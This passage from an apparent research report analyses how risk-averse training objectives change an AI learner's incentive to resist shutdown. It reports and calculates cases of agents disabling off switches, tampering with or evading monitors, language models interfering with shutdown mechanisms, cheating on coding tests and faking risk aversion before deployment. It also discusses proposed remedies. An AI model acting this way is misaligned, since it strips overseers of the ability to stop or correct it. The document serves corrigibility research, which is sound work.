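| Policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Policy gradient, fixed penalty at termination | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| TermPG, fixed penalty at termination | 8.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| TermPG, penalty for estimated cost at every step | 6.0 | 11.8 | 2.3 |

TermPG did better than the plain policy gradient in all six tests. In the coin task it scored 47% higher than the best ordinary method, although the paper's text reports a doubling. A fixed penalty at termination is the simplest way to use a human's intervention as a negative signal. This penalty improved the ordinary policy gradient's results with the human model but worsened them in Breakout, and it lowered TermPG's score in all three tasks shown. A penalty also increases the loss from being stopped, and CVaR would magnify that increase if terminations were rare.

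Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward only appear to conflict, because a learner that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true of their tasks, where the learner can influence the observer only by changing how it drives or plays. It can't hide the coins or disable the passenger's button. But if a learner could cover the camera, and doing so made terminations less likely, the cost model's networks would learn to assign that action a negative cost, just as they would for an action that the passenger liked.

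In all these tests, the learner is trained to maximize expected reward. To illustrate what CVaR might change, suppose a trip lasts up to 100 steps, and a car earns 1.3 points per step for driving briskly or 0.8 for driving gently. At each step, the passenger has a 0.5% chance of ending a brisk trip and a 0.1% chance of ending a gentle one.

| | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk driving | 102.5 | 7.3 |
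| Gentle driving | 76.2 | 20.7 |
| Brisk driving, passenger's button disabled | 130 | 130 |

Focusing on the worst outcomes makes the CVaR car drive more gently than the risk-neutral car. But the CVaR car would gain 109.3 points from disabling the button, about four times the 27.5 points the risk-neutral car would gain. An experiment without a button would show the improvement in driving but not the stronger incentive to avoid interruption.

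No person in these experiments reacted to the trained learner. The human model learned from recordings, so it could not simulate a passenger noticing a new trick or becoming suspicious. A real passenger might do either, which would give a learner that maximised its time in operation a reason to behave in ways the passenger doesn't notice.

### Shutdown tests of language models

Language models are the only learners here that researchers have repeatedly tested for resistance to shutdown itself. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises this work. Using questionnaires, Perez and colleagues (2023) found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave leading models an unfinished task, software tools and an explicit shutdown mechanism,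 and some models interfered with the mechanism. Other tests from 2026 examine whether models favour themselves in decisions about replacing software and whether they act to preserve another model. These results do not isolate risk attitude. A model might interfere because shutdown lowers its expected reward, because it gives bad outcomes extra weight, or because it puts the instruction to finish the task ahead of the shutdown, and the test would not distinguish between these causes. To separate them, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same rewards with different risk objectives, or keep the average outcome of a scenario fixed and vary only how bad the worst case is.

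A clean result in one environment might not carry over to another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that a learner is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that fit its training perfectly. Suppose the learner then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or enter one of several states where it can remain. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping some rewards gives an equally likely one that favours a state where it remains. With nine such states, the chance that the learner prefers shutdown is at most one in ten. The argument needs a discount factor close to 1, and it relies heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, which real training may not satisfy. It doesn't depend on the learner's attitude to risk, so it would apply even to a CVaR learner that had left its off switch alone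 throughout training.

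## When avoiding interruption is itself a gamble

The calculations so far mostly assumed that a learner could rule out interruption by giving up a fixed amount of reward. In practice, resistance can fail: the robot may not jam the switch properly, or an operator may notice and end the trip anyway. Because resisting is then a gamble, risk aversion may make an agent less likely to resist its off switch, depending on what the agent has to lose.

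### A sure return against a risky one

Suppose the operator has just ordered a stop. If the agent accepts, its return is 0.2 for certain, perhaps because it keeps the reward for boxes it has already delivered. If it resists, its return is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise.

A risk-neutral agent resists once $q$ exceeds 0.2. For a CVaR agent at $\alpha = 0.1$, resisting is worth $1 - (1-q)/0.1$ if the chance of failure is below 0.1, and 0 otherwise. This value is greater than 0.2 only when $q$ exceeds 0.92. At $q = 0.8$, for example, the risk-neutral agent resists and the CVaR agent accepts the stop.

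If the return after interruption is 0 instead of 0.2, the agent has nothing to lose by resisting, which removes the only deterrent. The risk-neutral agent then resists at any $q$ above 0. The CVaR agent gains by resisting once $q$ exceeds 0.9. Below that it is indifferent, so its objective no longer gives it a reason to accept interruption. An agent with an entropic objective gains by resisting at any $q$ above 0, because that measure gives every outcome some weight.

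A penalty for failed resistance restores the deterrent, and for the CVaR agent it can be tiny. If a failed attempt returns −0.01 instead of 0, the CVaR agent accepts the stop unless $q$ exceeds about 0.90. The same penalty deters a risk-neutral agent only when $q$ is below 0.01. Deterring the risk-neutral agent from an attempt that works half the time would require a penalty of 1.

The timing of the decision also matters, because an agent that tampers with its switch in advance doesn't know whether the operator will ever use it. Suppose an interruption has probability 0.01 and lowers the return from 1 to 0, with $\alpha = 0.05$. Tampering that works half the time reduces the probability of interruption to 0.005 and raises the CVaR from 0.8 to 0.9. This gain is 20 times the 0.005 that a risk-neutral learner would gain. A failed attempt leaves the learner no worse off than not trying, so risk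 aversion doesn't discourage tampering. If the operator interrupts half of all episodes, though, tampering doesn't raise the CVaR unless it works more than 90% of the time.

Tampering may also create new risks, such as an inspector finding the damage and stopping the robot. As long as all these bad outcomes fit inside the tail, CVaR multiplies the risks of discovery and interruption by the same $1/\alpha$, so the comparison between them doesn't change. A guaranteed loss, such as the time spent on a detour, isn't multiplied. Compared with a risk-neutral objective, CVaR therefore favours reliable prevention that sacrifices little reward, and it discourages resistance that could leave the agent worse off than accepting interruption.

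### Paying an AI not to rebel

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill base a safety proposal on the same reasoning in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They consider a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. If it openly starts making paperclips, the developers will modify it or shut it down, so it loses little if it rebels and fails. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose giving AIs something to lose. Companies would pay them in money or computing time, let them spend it as they like after some vetting, and train them to be risk-averse about resources.

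The form of risk aversion they recommend is *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. An AI with wealth $w$ has utility

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\beta w},$$

where $w$ includes the present value of future payments and $\beta$ sets the degree of risk aversion. Their main example uses $\beta = 0.01$ per dollar. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a coin flip between $100 and nothing.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring almost unlimited resources, with a utility of practically 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will really pay the promised amount $x$. It prefers to cooperate when

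$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which requires $x$ to exceed $100 \ln 51$, or about $393.2. An offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe's resources, even if it were sure of getting paid.

The required offer shrinks quickly as the AI's trust grows. If the AI thought it had a 90% chance of being paid, $82 would be enough. But if it considers a successful rebellion at least as likely as payment, no amount is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might rebel for this reason, just as the CVaR agent resists once $q$ exceeds 0.92. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their misalignment or do safety research in return for payment.

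Paying an AI wages that stop at shutdown could also give it a new reason to avoid its off switch. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shutdown that would forfeit $500 of future wages. Under the entropic measure, an AI with $\beta = 0.01$ would pay up to $91 to rule it out, compared with $5 for a risk-neutral AI. A lump sum that the AI could direct even after shutdown would not have this effect. Thornley and MacAskill suggest wages for ongoing work and lump sums for single tasks such as revealing misalignment, so the choice between them would also affect how the AI responds to its off switch.

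### How this differs from CVaR

CARA agents value gambles by the entropic risk measure, like the entropic learners discussed earlier, but they are cautious about a different quantity. A CVaR learner is cautious about the return of a training episode, while Thornley and MacAskill's AI is cautious about the resources it owns.

*Risk-Averse AIs* describes one method that keeps the training risk-neutral. Developers pay the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning and size each payment so that the total change in the AI's utility is proportional to its return. Training that raises the expected return then also raises the expected utility of wealth. Because the training objective is still the expected return, an AI trained this way would keep whatever incentive a risk-neutral learner has to avoid interruptions.

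An agent that maximizes CVaR responds differently to the same offers. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a 51% chance of $394 has a CVaR of 0, and so does a 50% chance of the universe, because both fail far more than 10% of the time. Raising the $394 to a million dollars would leave the CVaR at 0. Thornley and MacAskill also warn about an AI so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The CVaR agent makes this choice because it values the theft at $9 and cooperation at 0, whereas the AI with $\beta = 0.01$ cooperates.

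When both options are likely to succeed, the payment needed to secure a CVaR agent's cooperation grows with the prize for rebelling. Suppose cooperation has a 99% chance of yielding a payment $x$, and rebellion has a 95% chance of yielding $W$. The CVaR agent values these options at $0.9x$ and $0.5W$, so $x$ must exceed 56% of $W$. The CARA agent would cooperate for $321, however large $W$ is, because its utility can never exceed 1.

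CVaR is a *rank-dependent* attitude to risk, in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others. Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA partly because rank-dependent agents can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. An agent that violates them may fall for a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money. When Gagne and Dayan's CVaR agent abandons its plan on reaching state B, it shows the kind of inconsistency that worries Thornley and MacAskill.

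A CARA agent also makes the same choices regardless of its wealth or any other independent risks it faces. Trainers can therefore reward the right choice without knowing what the AI owns or expects to earn, and the AI doesn't become more willing to gamble as its savings grow. A CVaR learner's choices can change with its other risks. For example, adding the risk of a flat battery to a robot's other risks can push interruptions out of its worst-case tail and change how much reward it would give up to prevent them.

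Repetition also changes the choices of some risk-averse agents. The CVaR warehouse robot refused one outdoor job with a 10% shutdown risk but accepted 100 of them as a single episode. In contrast, a CARA agent that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set. Thornley and MacAskill make this point against *constant relative risk aversion*, under which people take larger gambles as they get richer, but it counts against CVaR too.

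### Objections to risk-averse AIs

Paying a misaligned AI gives it resources that it could use against its developers. Thornley and MacAskill compare the payments to the expensive wine a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their ability to stage a coup but may reduce their wish to. An outsider could try to outbid the developers, but if the AI thought the developers had a 51% chance of paying it $394 and the outsider had at most a 50% chance of paying, it would refuse the outsider even if offered the whole universe. This reply depends on the AI trusting the developers more than the outsider, and the developers would have to earn that trust by keeping their promises.

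Bad outcomes cause more difficulty because CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. The AI therefore cares enormously about catastrophes and might take over to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and that faces a 20% risk of a catastrophe producing 2,000 red paperclips. A successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe, so rebelling with a 50% chance of success reduces the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but if the AI gets paid, it can make 394 blue paperclips, which offset about 98% of the catastrophe's disutility. Because payment isn't certain, a 9.8% risk of an unmitigated catastrophe remains. The AI cooperates, but the margin is less than 0.02% of the total disutility, and a slightly lower chance of payment would reverse the choice.

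The same concern could lead the AI to disobey instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe. If it expects to receive and spend its payment in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe happens, it would follow an instruction that makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. If it expects to do so in only 50% of those cases, it would tolerate only a doubling. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this tolerance doesn't fully solve the problem when the initial risk is very low, because an instruction could then multiply the risk by a thousand. An order to shut down could be such an instruction if the AI's current work guards against something it regards as a catastrophe. They recommend combining risk aversion with goals that respect rules and instructions, so that a catastrophe, for the AI, would consist of egregious disobedience.

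An AI might also prefer takeover because it makes the distant future more predictable. The calculation in *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests this matters very little. In a version where a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, the required payment rises from the equivalent of 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18, however unpredictable the other outcomes are.

Training could go wrong in other ways. An AI that learns caution might become timid or regretful in general, and a misaligned AI might be too cautious to accept any deal. An AI that understood its training could also fake risk aversion until deployment. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is simple enough to learn early, perhaps before an AI can deceive its trainers. They acknowledge that this is speculative, and that developers can't safely test an AI's risk aversion by giving it a real opportunity to take over.

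### Does caution at low stakes carry over to high stakes?

Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, but the proposal depends on how an AI behaves when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at small stakes carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes up to $100 and then offered it hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test, the model could choose a "Cooperate" option with a good chance of a moderate prize or a riskier option with a lower chance of a vastly larger one.

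| Training | How often the model chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) | 39% |
| Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |
| Fine-tuning with some exactly tied choices | 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. Training clearly transfers, but they acknowledge that a failsafe with a failure rate of about 30% isn't reliable.

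In a follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to adopt a risk-averse character instead of showing them worked gambles. They wrote first-person descriptions with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with one of these descriptions in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student, which did not see the description, learned to answer as the teacher would. The training situations were open-ended and contained no menus of numerical gambles like those in the test.

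One test question gives the model a balance of $70,000 and a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses the whole balance. The CARA agent takes the smaller prize because it is less likely to lose everything. A CVaR agent is indifferent for any $\alpha$ up to 0.14, takes the smaller prize for $\alpha$ between 0.14 and about 0.23, and takes the larger one above that. A model that passes this test therefore hasn't learned caution about the worst 5% or 10% of outcomes.

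Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. They then changed the form of the questions, for example by embedding the choice in a longer task, requiring a tool call or replacing the numbers with words such as "likely". On four such variations, their best Qwen students chose the right option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by the earlier methods. These students were the best of twelve versions for each model, which makes the result look better than it is. On the Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. When a question asked how to divide a budget without listing options, models trained by the earlier methods often put the whole budget on the gamble. The larger Gemma student was instead too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference.

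As a side effect, the training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Their "survival instinct", measured by a questionnaire, moved in different directions in different models. The questionnaire is the closest these experiments come to testing whether a model would accept shutdown, and its results don't support the idea that training a model to be risk-averse reliably makes it more or less willing to do so.

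Some current models are more cautious at higher stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured their *risk premium*, the share of a gamble's expected value that they would give up for certainty. As the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, the premium rose from about 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. Even a 24% premium is far too small to make deals cheap. In place of a coin flip with an expected value of $10 million, a model with that premium would accept $7.6 million, whereas a CARA agent with $\beta = 0.01$ would accept $69.

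All these results come from choices about money and other resources. Separate work trains language models on the tail of their returns. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues that applies CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback to reduce rare but harmful outputs. A model trained that way could be cautious about low-scoring answers and still be risk-neutral about money.

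### The off-switch game with a risk-averse robot

So far the agent has pursued its own return or wealth, and the operator's decision has mattered only because it affected these. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose payoff is the same as the human's. The robot can take an action worth $U$ to the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the human decide whether it goes ahead. The robot is unsure of $U$, but the human knows it at least roughly.

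If the human is rational, she allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise, so deferring gives the larger of $U$ and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot maximising the expected payoff never loses by deferring, and that it strictly gains if $U$ could be either positive or negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, the payoff from deferring is never lower than the payoff from acting or from switching off, so deferring is at least as good under any monotone risk measure. However, the robot may not strictly gain under such a measure, even if $U$ could be either positive or negative.

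Suppose $U$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The table also includes a human who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Robot's choice | Mean payoff | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.4 | −5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 0.9 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | 0.76 | −0.5 |

With the erring human, there is a 1% chance that the action is harmful and she allows it. This outcome fills a tenth of the tail, and shutdowns, whether correct or mistaken, fill the rest and are worth 0, so the CVaR is $-5 \times 0.1 = -0.5$. The risk-neutral robot still defers, but the CVaR robot switches itself off. It would defer only if $\alpha$ were above 0.24. The CVaR robot remains under control but does no work, even though its work would benefit the human on average.

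People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/b})$, where a larger $b$ means more mistakes. If she has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping an action worth 1, she has only about a 1 in 59,000 chance of wrongly allowing one worth −5. Deferring then has a CVaR of about −0.00008. The robot would still switch itself off, but a very small reward for staying available would make it defer instead.

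Risk aversion can also lead the robot to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth 1, the human wrongly stops it 10% of the time, and disabling the switch costs 0.2. Disabling the switch and acting is then worth 0.8. Deferring is worth 0.9 on average, so the risk-neutral robot leaves the switch enabled. But deferring has a CVaR of 0 at level 0.1, so the CVaR robot disables the switch. If the robot is wrong about the value of its action, the human can no longer correct it.

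The argument for deferring also requires the robot to treat the human's decision as information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human pressed the button at random, deferring would never be better than the better of the other two choices. The CVaR learners in the earlier sections are in a similar position, because their training data record an interruption as a low return or a forced action, with nothing to indicate that the operator had a good reason for it.

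## Ways to remove the incentive from a tail-focused learner

A designer can't easily tell a learner why the operator pressed the button, but can change what the learner counts when the button is pressed. Researchers have proposed several such changes for learners that maximise expected return. The conclusions about CVaR below come from calculations made for this report, not from that research. Most of the remedies can be adapted to CVaR, usually by giving the learner a replacement return with the same distribution as the one it lost, whereas a risk-neutral learner needs only the same mean.

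### Deleting interrupted episodes

The simplest idea is to discard every episode in which the operator intervened. This would work if the remaining episodes were a fair sample, but they usually aren't, because operators tend to intervene for a reason.

Suppose a trip to the yard returns 10 in dry weather and 2 in rain, and it rains half the time. The mean is 6, so a robot that could get 7 indoors should stay there. Now suppose the operator stops 90% of the rainy trips and the program deletes those trips from the training data. Only one in eleven of the remaining yard trips is rainy, so their mean return rises to 9.3. The robot learns to go to the yard, where the operator will stop it more often. Deleting the interrupted trips removes the penalty for being interrupted, but it also creates an incentive to enter situations that call for interruption.

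The bias can be much larger for a tail-focused learner. Suppose rain falls on 5% of yard trips, a rainy trip returns 0, a dry trip returns 10, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The operator again stops 90% of rainy trips.

| Value of going to the yard | All trips, nobody interrupts | Interrupted trips deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 0 | 8.95 |

Deletion raises the mean by 0.45 and the CVaR by 20 times as much. If indoor work returned 8 for certain, the risk-neutral robot would go to the yard with or without deletion. The CVaR robot should stay inside, but after deletion it would go out, because the operator's interventions have hidden the outcomes that the team chose CVaR to avoid.

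Deleting interrupted trips can distort the tail even if the operator's interruptions don't depend on how a trip is going. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of interruption and a reward of −1. A 20-step trip then has an 82% chance of finishing, but a 200-step trip has only a 13% chance. If 5% of trips take 200 steps and the rest take 20, deletion reduces the share of long trips in the data to 0.9%. The CVaR at 0.05 improves from −200 to about −51, although no trip is any shorter.

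A statistician would correct for this by weighting each surviving episode by one over its chance of surviving. The correction is right on average but unreliable in the tail. In the table's example, 1,000 yard trips would include about 50 in the rain, of which about five would survive, each counting ten times. If only two happened to survive, the estimated CVaR would be about 6 instead of 0. As the operator's interruptions become more reliable, the weights grow without limit and the rainy trips disappear from the data.

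### Carrying on from the cut-off

Truncation keeps the rewards that the learner collected before the interruption and estimates the rest. Pardo and colleagues justify this by splitting the value of a state into the reward expected before the cut-off and the discounted value of the state where the data stop. They tested the rule with PPO on the simulated Hopper. The training episodes lasted only a few hundred steps, but the learner that bootstrapped from an estimate at the cut-off hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. It did much better than standard PPO. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets, and 50-step training episodes left time for about one target. The bootstrapping learner again did far better than standard PPO when the test lasted 1,000 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the rule,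 especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

Pardo and colleagues also show what a learner may do if it treats a cut-off as the end of its rewards and can predict when it will come. When they gave PPO the remaining time as an input, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain extra distance. A robot that treated a scheduled shutdown the same way might behave similarly.

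All of this concerns expected returns. Filling in the mean return after an interruption doesn't work for CVaR, because it raises the CVaR of a risky state. Suppose that carrying on from a certain state returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The CVaR at 0.1, which is the mean of the worst 10% of returns, is 0. If the operator interrupts 90% of visits and the program fills in the mean, the recorded returns are 5 in 90% of cases, 0 in 5% and 10 in 5%, and their CVaR is 2.5. If the learner could instead get a certain return of 2 elsewhere, it would take it if nobody ever interrupted, but would choose the risky state if the operator interrupted 90% of visits.

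The error of replacing an uncertain return with its mean can raise the CVaR but never lower it, so a tail-focused learner that bootstraps from a mean may learn to seek interruption.

Filling in 0 or 10 with equal probability restores the correct CVaR however often the operator interrupts. A learner that stores return distributions and bootstraps at every step gets this result by using its usual target, the distribution of $r + \gamma Z(s')$, as if no interruption had occurred. With a CVaR policy gradient, the program also has to draw a value from the stored distribution and add it to the rewards collected so far before it ranks the episodes.

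How much this matters depends on where the operator intervenes. In the earlier batch of 1,000 trips, ordinary returns ranged evenly from 80 to 100, and the 10% of trips that the operator interrupted returned 0 and made up the whole tail. If the operator chose those trips at random and stopped them at the start, replacing their returns with the mean of 90 would give a CVaR of 80.56 at level 0.05, and replacing them with random draws from the ordinary returns would give 80.50. The difference is negligible because the interrupted trips were no riskier than the others. The error is much larger if the operator steps in when the outcome is uncertain.

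A nested risk measure again needs only one number, because it assigns each state a single risk-adjusted value. The program fills in that value (0 in the example) instead of the mean. For static CVaR, one number is enough only if the learner also tracks its return budget. The program then fills in the expected shortfall of continuing from the current state with the current budget.

The program needs data to estimate the value it fills in after a cut-off. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and recommend varied starting states so that the learner explores the region beyond the cut-off. If the operator stops the robot in every storm, the data contain nothing about how badly a storm can end. The learner might estimate the mean outcome from similar weather, but the worst few per cent of outcomes are harder to estimate.

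### Paying the learner for what it loses

Instead of estimating the missing rewards inside the update, a designer can pay the learner when the operator interrupts it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong. The agent has one utility function $U_N$ for normal operation and another, $U_S$, for shutting down properly. Once someone presses the button, it receives $U_S$ plus a compensation

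$$K = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_N|a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_S|a].$$

If normal operation is worth 44 in expectation and a proper shutdown is worth 10, the compensation $K$ is 34. The agent then expects 44 whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to prevent or cause the press. Without the compensation, it would favour whichever utility function had the higher expected value.

For a CVaR learner, this compensation is too large. Suppose again that carrying on returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, and that an interruption returns 0 before compensation. The compensation equals the expected loss, which is 5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner values carrying on at 0 and a certain interruption at 5, so it would give up any amount less than 5 to make interruption certain. But it gains nothing from a higher chance of interruption if that chance stays at or below 80%, because returns of 0 still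 fill the worst 10% of outcomes.

The correct payment for a nested measure follows from translation equivariance. Let $V_\rho(s)$ be the risk-adjusted value of carrying on from state $s$ and $V_\rho^{INT}(s)$ the risk-adjusted value of what happens after an interruption there. Paying

$$K_\rho(s) = V_\rho(s) - V_\rho^{INT}(s)$$

raises the value of the interrupted branch to exactly $V_\rho(s)$. Both branches then have the same value, so the probability of interruption drops out of every earlier calculation. In the example the correct payment is 0. With the entropic measure at $\beta = 0.5$ it would be 1.37, which lies between the CVaR payment and the risk-neutral payment of 5.

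For static CVaR, there may be no correct fixed payment. Suppose the robot enters the risky state on 15% of trips and gets a return of 10 on all the others. The table gives the CVaR of the whole trip at level 0.1.

| Payment at an interruption | Operator never interrupts | Interrupts a third of visits | Interrupts every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
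| 5, the expected loss | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 or 10, by a coin toss | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A fixed payment would have to be 5 in the middle column and 2.5 in the last column to make the learner indifferent. The coin toss works in both because it gives the trip the same distribution of returns whether or not the operator intervenes. The same reasoning holds for any measure that depends only on the distribution of the return, including the mean, value-at-risk and the entropic measure. The designer doesn't need to know $\alpha$, but does need the distribution of what the learner would have earned, given the state and return budget.

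The payment must also take account of everything the learner knows. Suppose the robot can see that a job is about to return 0 before the operator can, and that it can provoke an interruption. If the payment is fixed at 5, the robot can provoke an interruption whenever it foresees a 0, and so return 5 or 10 instead of 0 or 10. This raises the mean by 2.5 and the CVaR at level 0.1 by 5, so the robot gains on both measures. If the payment were instead a fresh coin toss for 0 or 10, the mean would still rise by 2.5, but the CVaR would stay at 0 because a quarter of trips would still return 0.

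Arbital describes a similar failure in a variant that makes the agent treat the chance of a button press as fixed at 25%. The agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if and only if the ticket loses. It would then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

### Rewarding the learner as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a less direct approach. He calls an agent *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid changes to its goal, including shutdown, that people send through designated channels. His method first lets the agent refuse such a change without losing any reward, so it has no reason to give up reward to avoid interruption in some other way.

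Each action now consists of an ordinary action $a$ and a decision to refuse ($i = 0$) or accept ($i = 1$). Let $Q(s, a_0)$ be the value, under the original goal, of taking $a$ in state $s$ and refusing. The method replaces the original reward with

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}\{i = 1\},$$

where $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting. It also sets the discount factor to 0, so the agent considers only this immediate reward. Using the round figures from the off-switch grid, with interruptions half the time and $\delta = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

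| Action | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 44 | 44 |
| Direct route, accept | −28 | 45 |
| Disable the switch, refuse | 40 | 40 |
| Disable the switch, accept | 40 | 41 |

The agent takes the direct route and accepts the interruption if it comes. It gains nothing by triggering an interruption on purpose, because it receives the bonus whether or not anyone presses the button, as long as it is willing to be interrupted.

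Orseau and Armstrong keep the reward unchanged and use an update rule whose target omits overrides. They have to assume that an interruption only replaces the agent's action. Hudson changes the reward, which allows the agent to know about its off switch and the designer to use policy gradients as well as Q-learning. But the program must estimate what would happen after a refusal, so some refusals have to succeed during training. Similarly, Orseau and Armstrong's method requires a button that sometimes fails.

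Hudson tested the method in a grid with two kinds of interruption tile, each with its own disabling button. One kind sent a designated shutdown signal, which the agent was supposed to accept, and the other sent an undesignated signal. Each tile stopped the agent 90% of the time. Across 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, or 92% when the undesignated tile was already off. The standard agent accepted it in 6% and 8% of runs, respectively. Hudson also trained an agent that was unable to refuse. With the undesignated tile off, that agent disabled the designated switch in 80% of runs.

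Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only instructions in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When he described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still tried to cheat in 92% of cases, as intended, because the method leaves the original goal in place and only makes the model easier to stop.

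Hudson's argument uses expected value to define $Q$ but hardly depends on it otherwise. The agent receives the transformed reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out, so the reward isn't random, and any reasonable risk measure ranks non-random rewards in the same order. In the table, switching the original goal to CVaR at 0.05 would change only the −28, which would become −100, and the transformed rewards don't depend on that number.

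A designer could therefore replace $Q$ with a nested risk-adjusted value or, for static CVaR, with a value that also depends on the return budget. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage ways of preventing updates that lose no reward, so disrupting the channel has to reduce reward at least slightly. Under CVaR, that loss has to fall in the tail. Suppose a detour to the disabling button makes the robot miss a bonus for finishing early, which it earns only on good trips. The worst 5% of trips are the same with or without the detour, so both routes have the same CVaR and the robot has no reason to avoid disabling the switch.

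The risk measure also has to go inside $Q$. Suppose a program instead gave the agent transformed rewards of about 45 per step and then maximised the CVaR of their total over an episode. A ten-step episode would total about 450, and one that the operator stopped after three steps would total about 135. Interrupted episodes would again fall in the tail, so the agent would again have an incentive to avoid them.

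### Making the learner neutral about episode length

An agent that doesn't care how long its episodes last has less reason to resist an early end. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length, and to choose at random between episodes of different lengths.

They group *mini-episodes* in the same grid into a *meta-episode*. The agent collects coins, and it can press a button that delays the end of the mini-episode. In mini-episode $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

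$$\lambda^{\,N_i(l) - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $l$ is the length of the mini-episode, $N_i(l)$ is how often the agent has already chosen that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the highest coin value the agent could collect in that length. The base $\lambda$ is below 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second mini-episode gets 95% of the usual reward, and one that switches gets 105%. The agent can't tell the mini-episodes apart, so it can't take turns. The best it can do is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as many coins as possible in the length it has chosen. Thornley and colleagues call this reward function *DReST*, for discounted reward for same-length trajectories.

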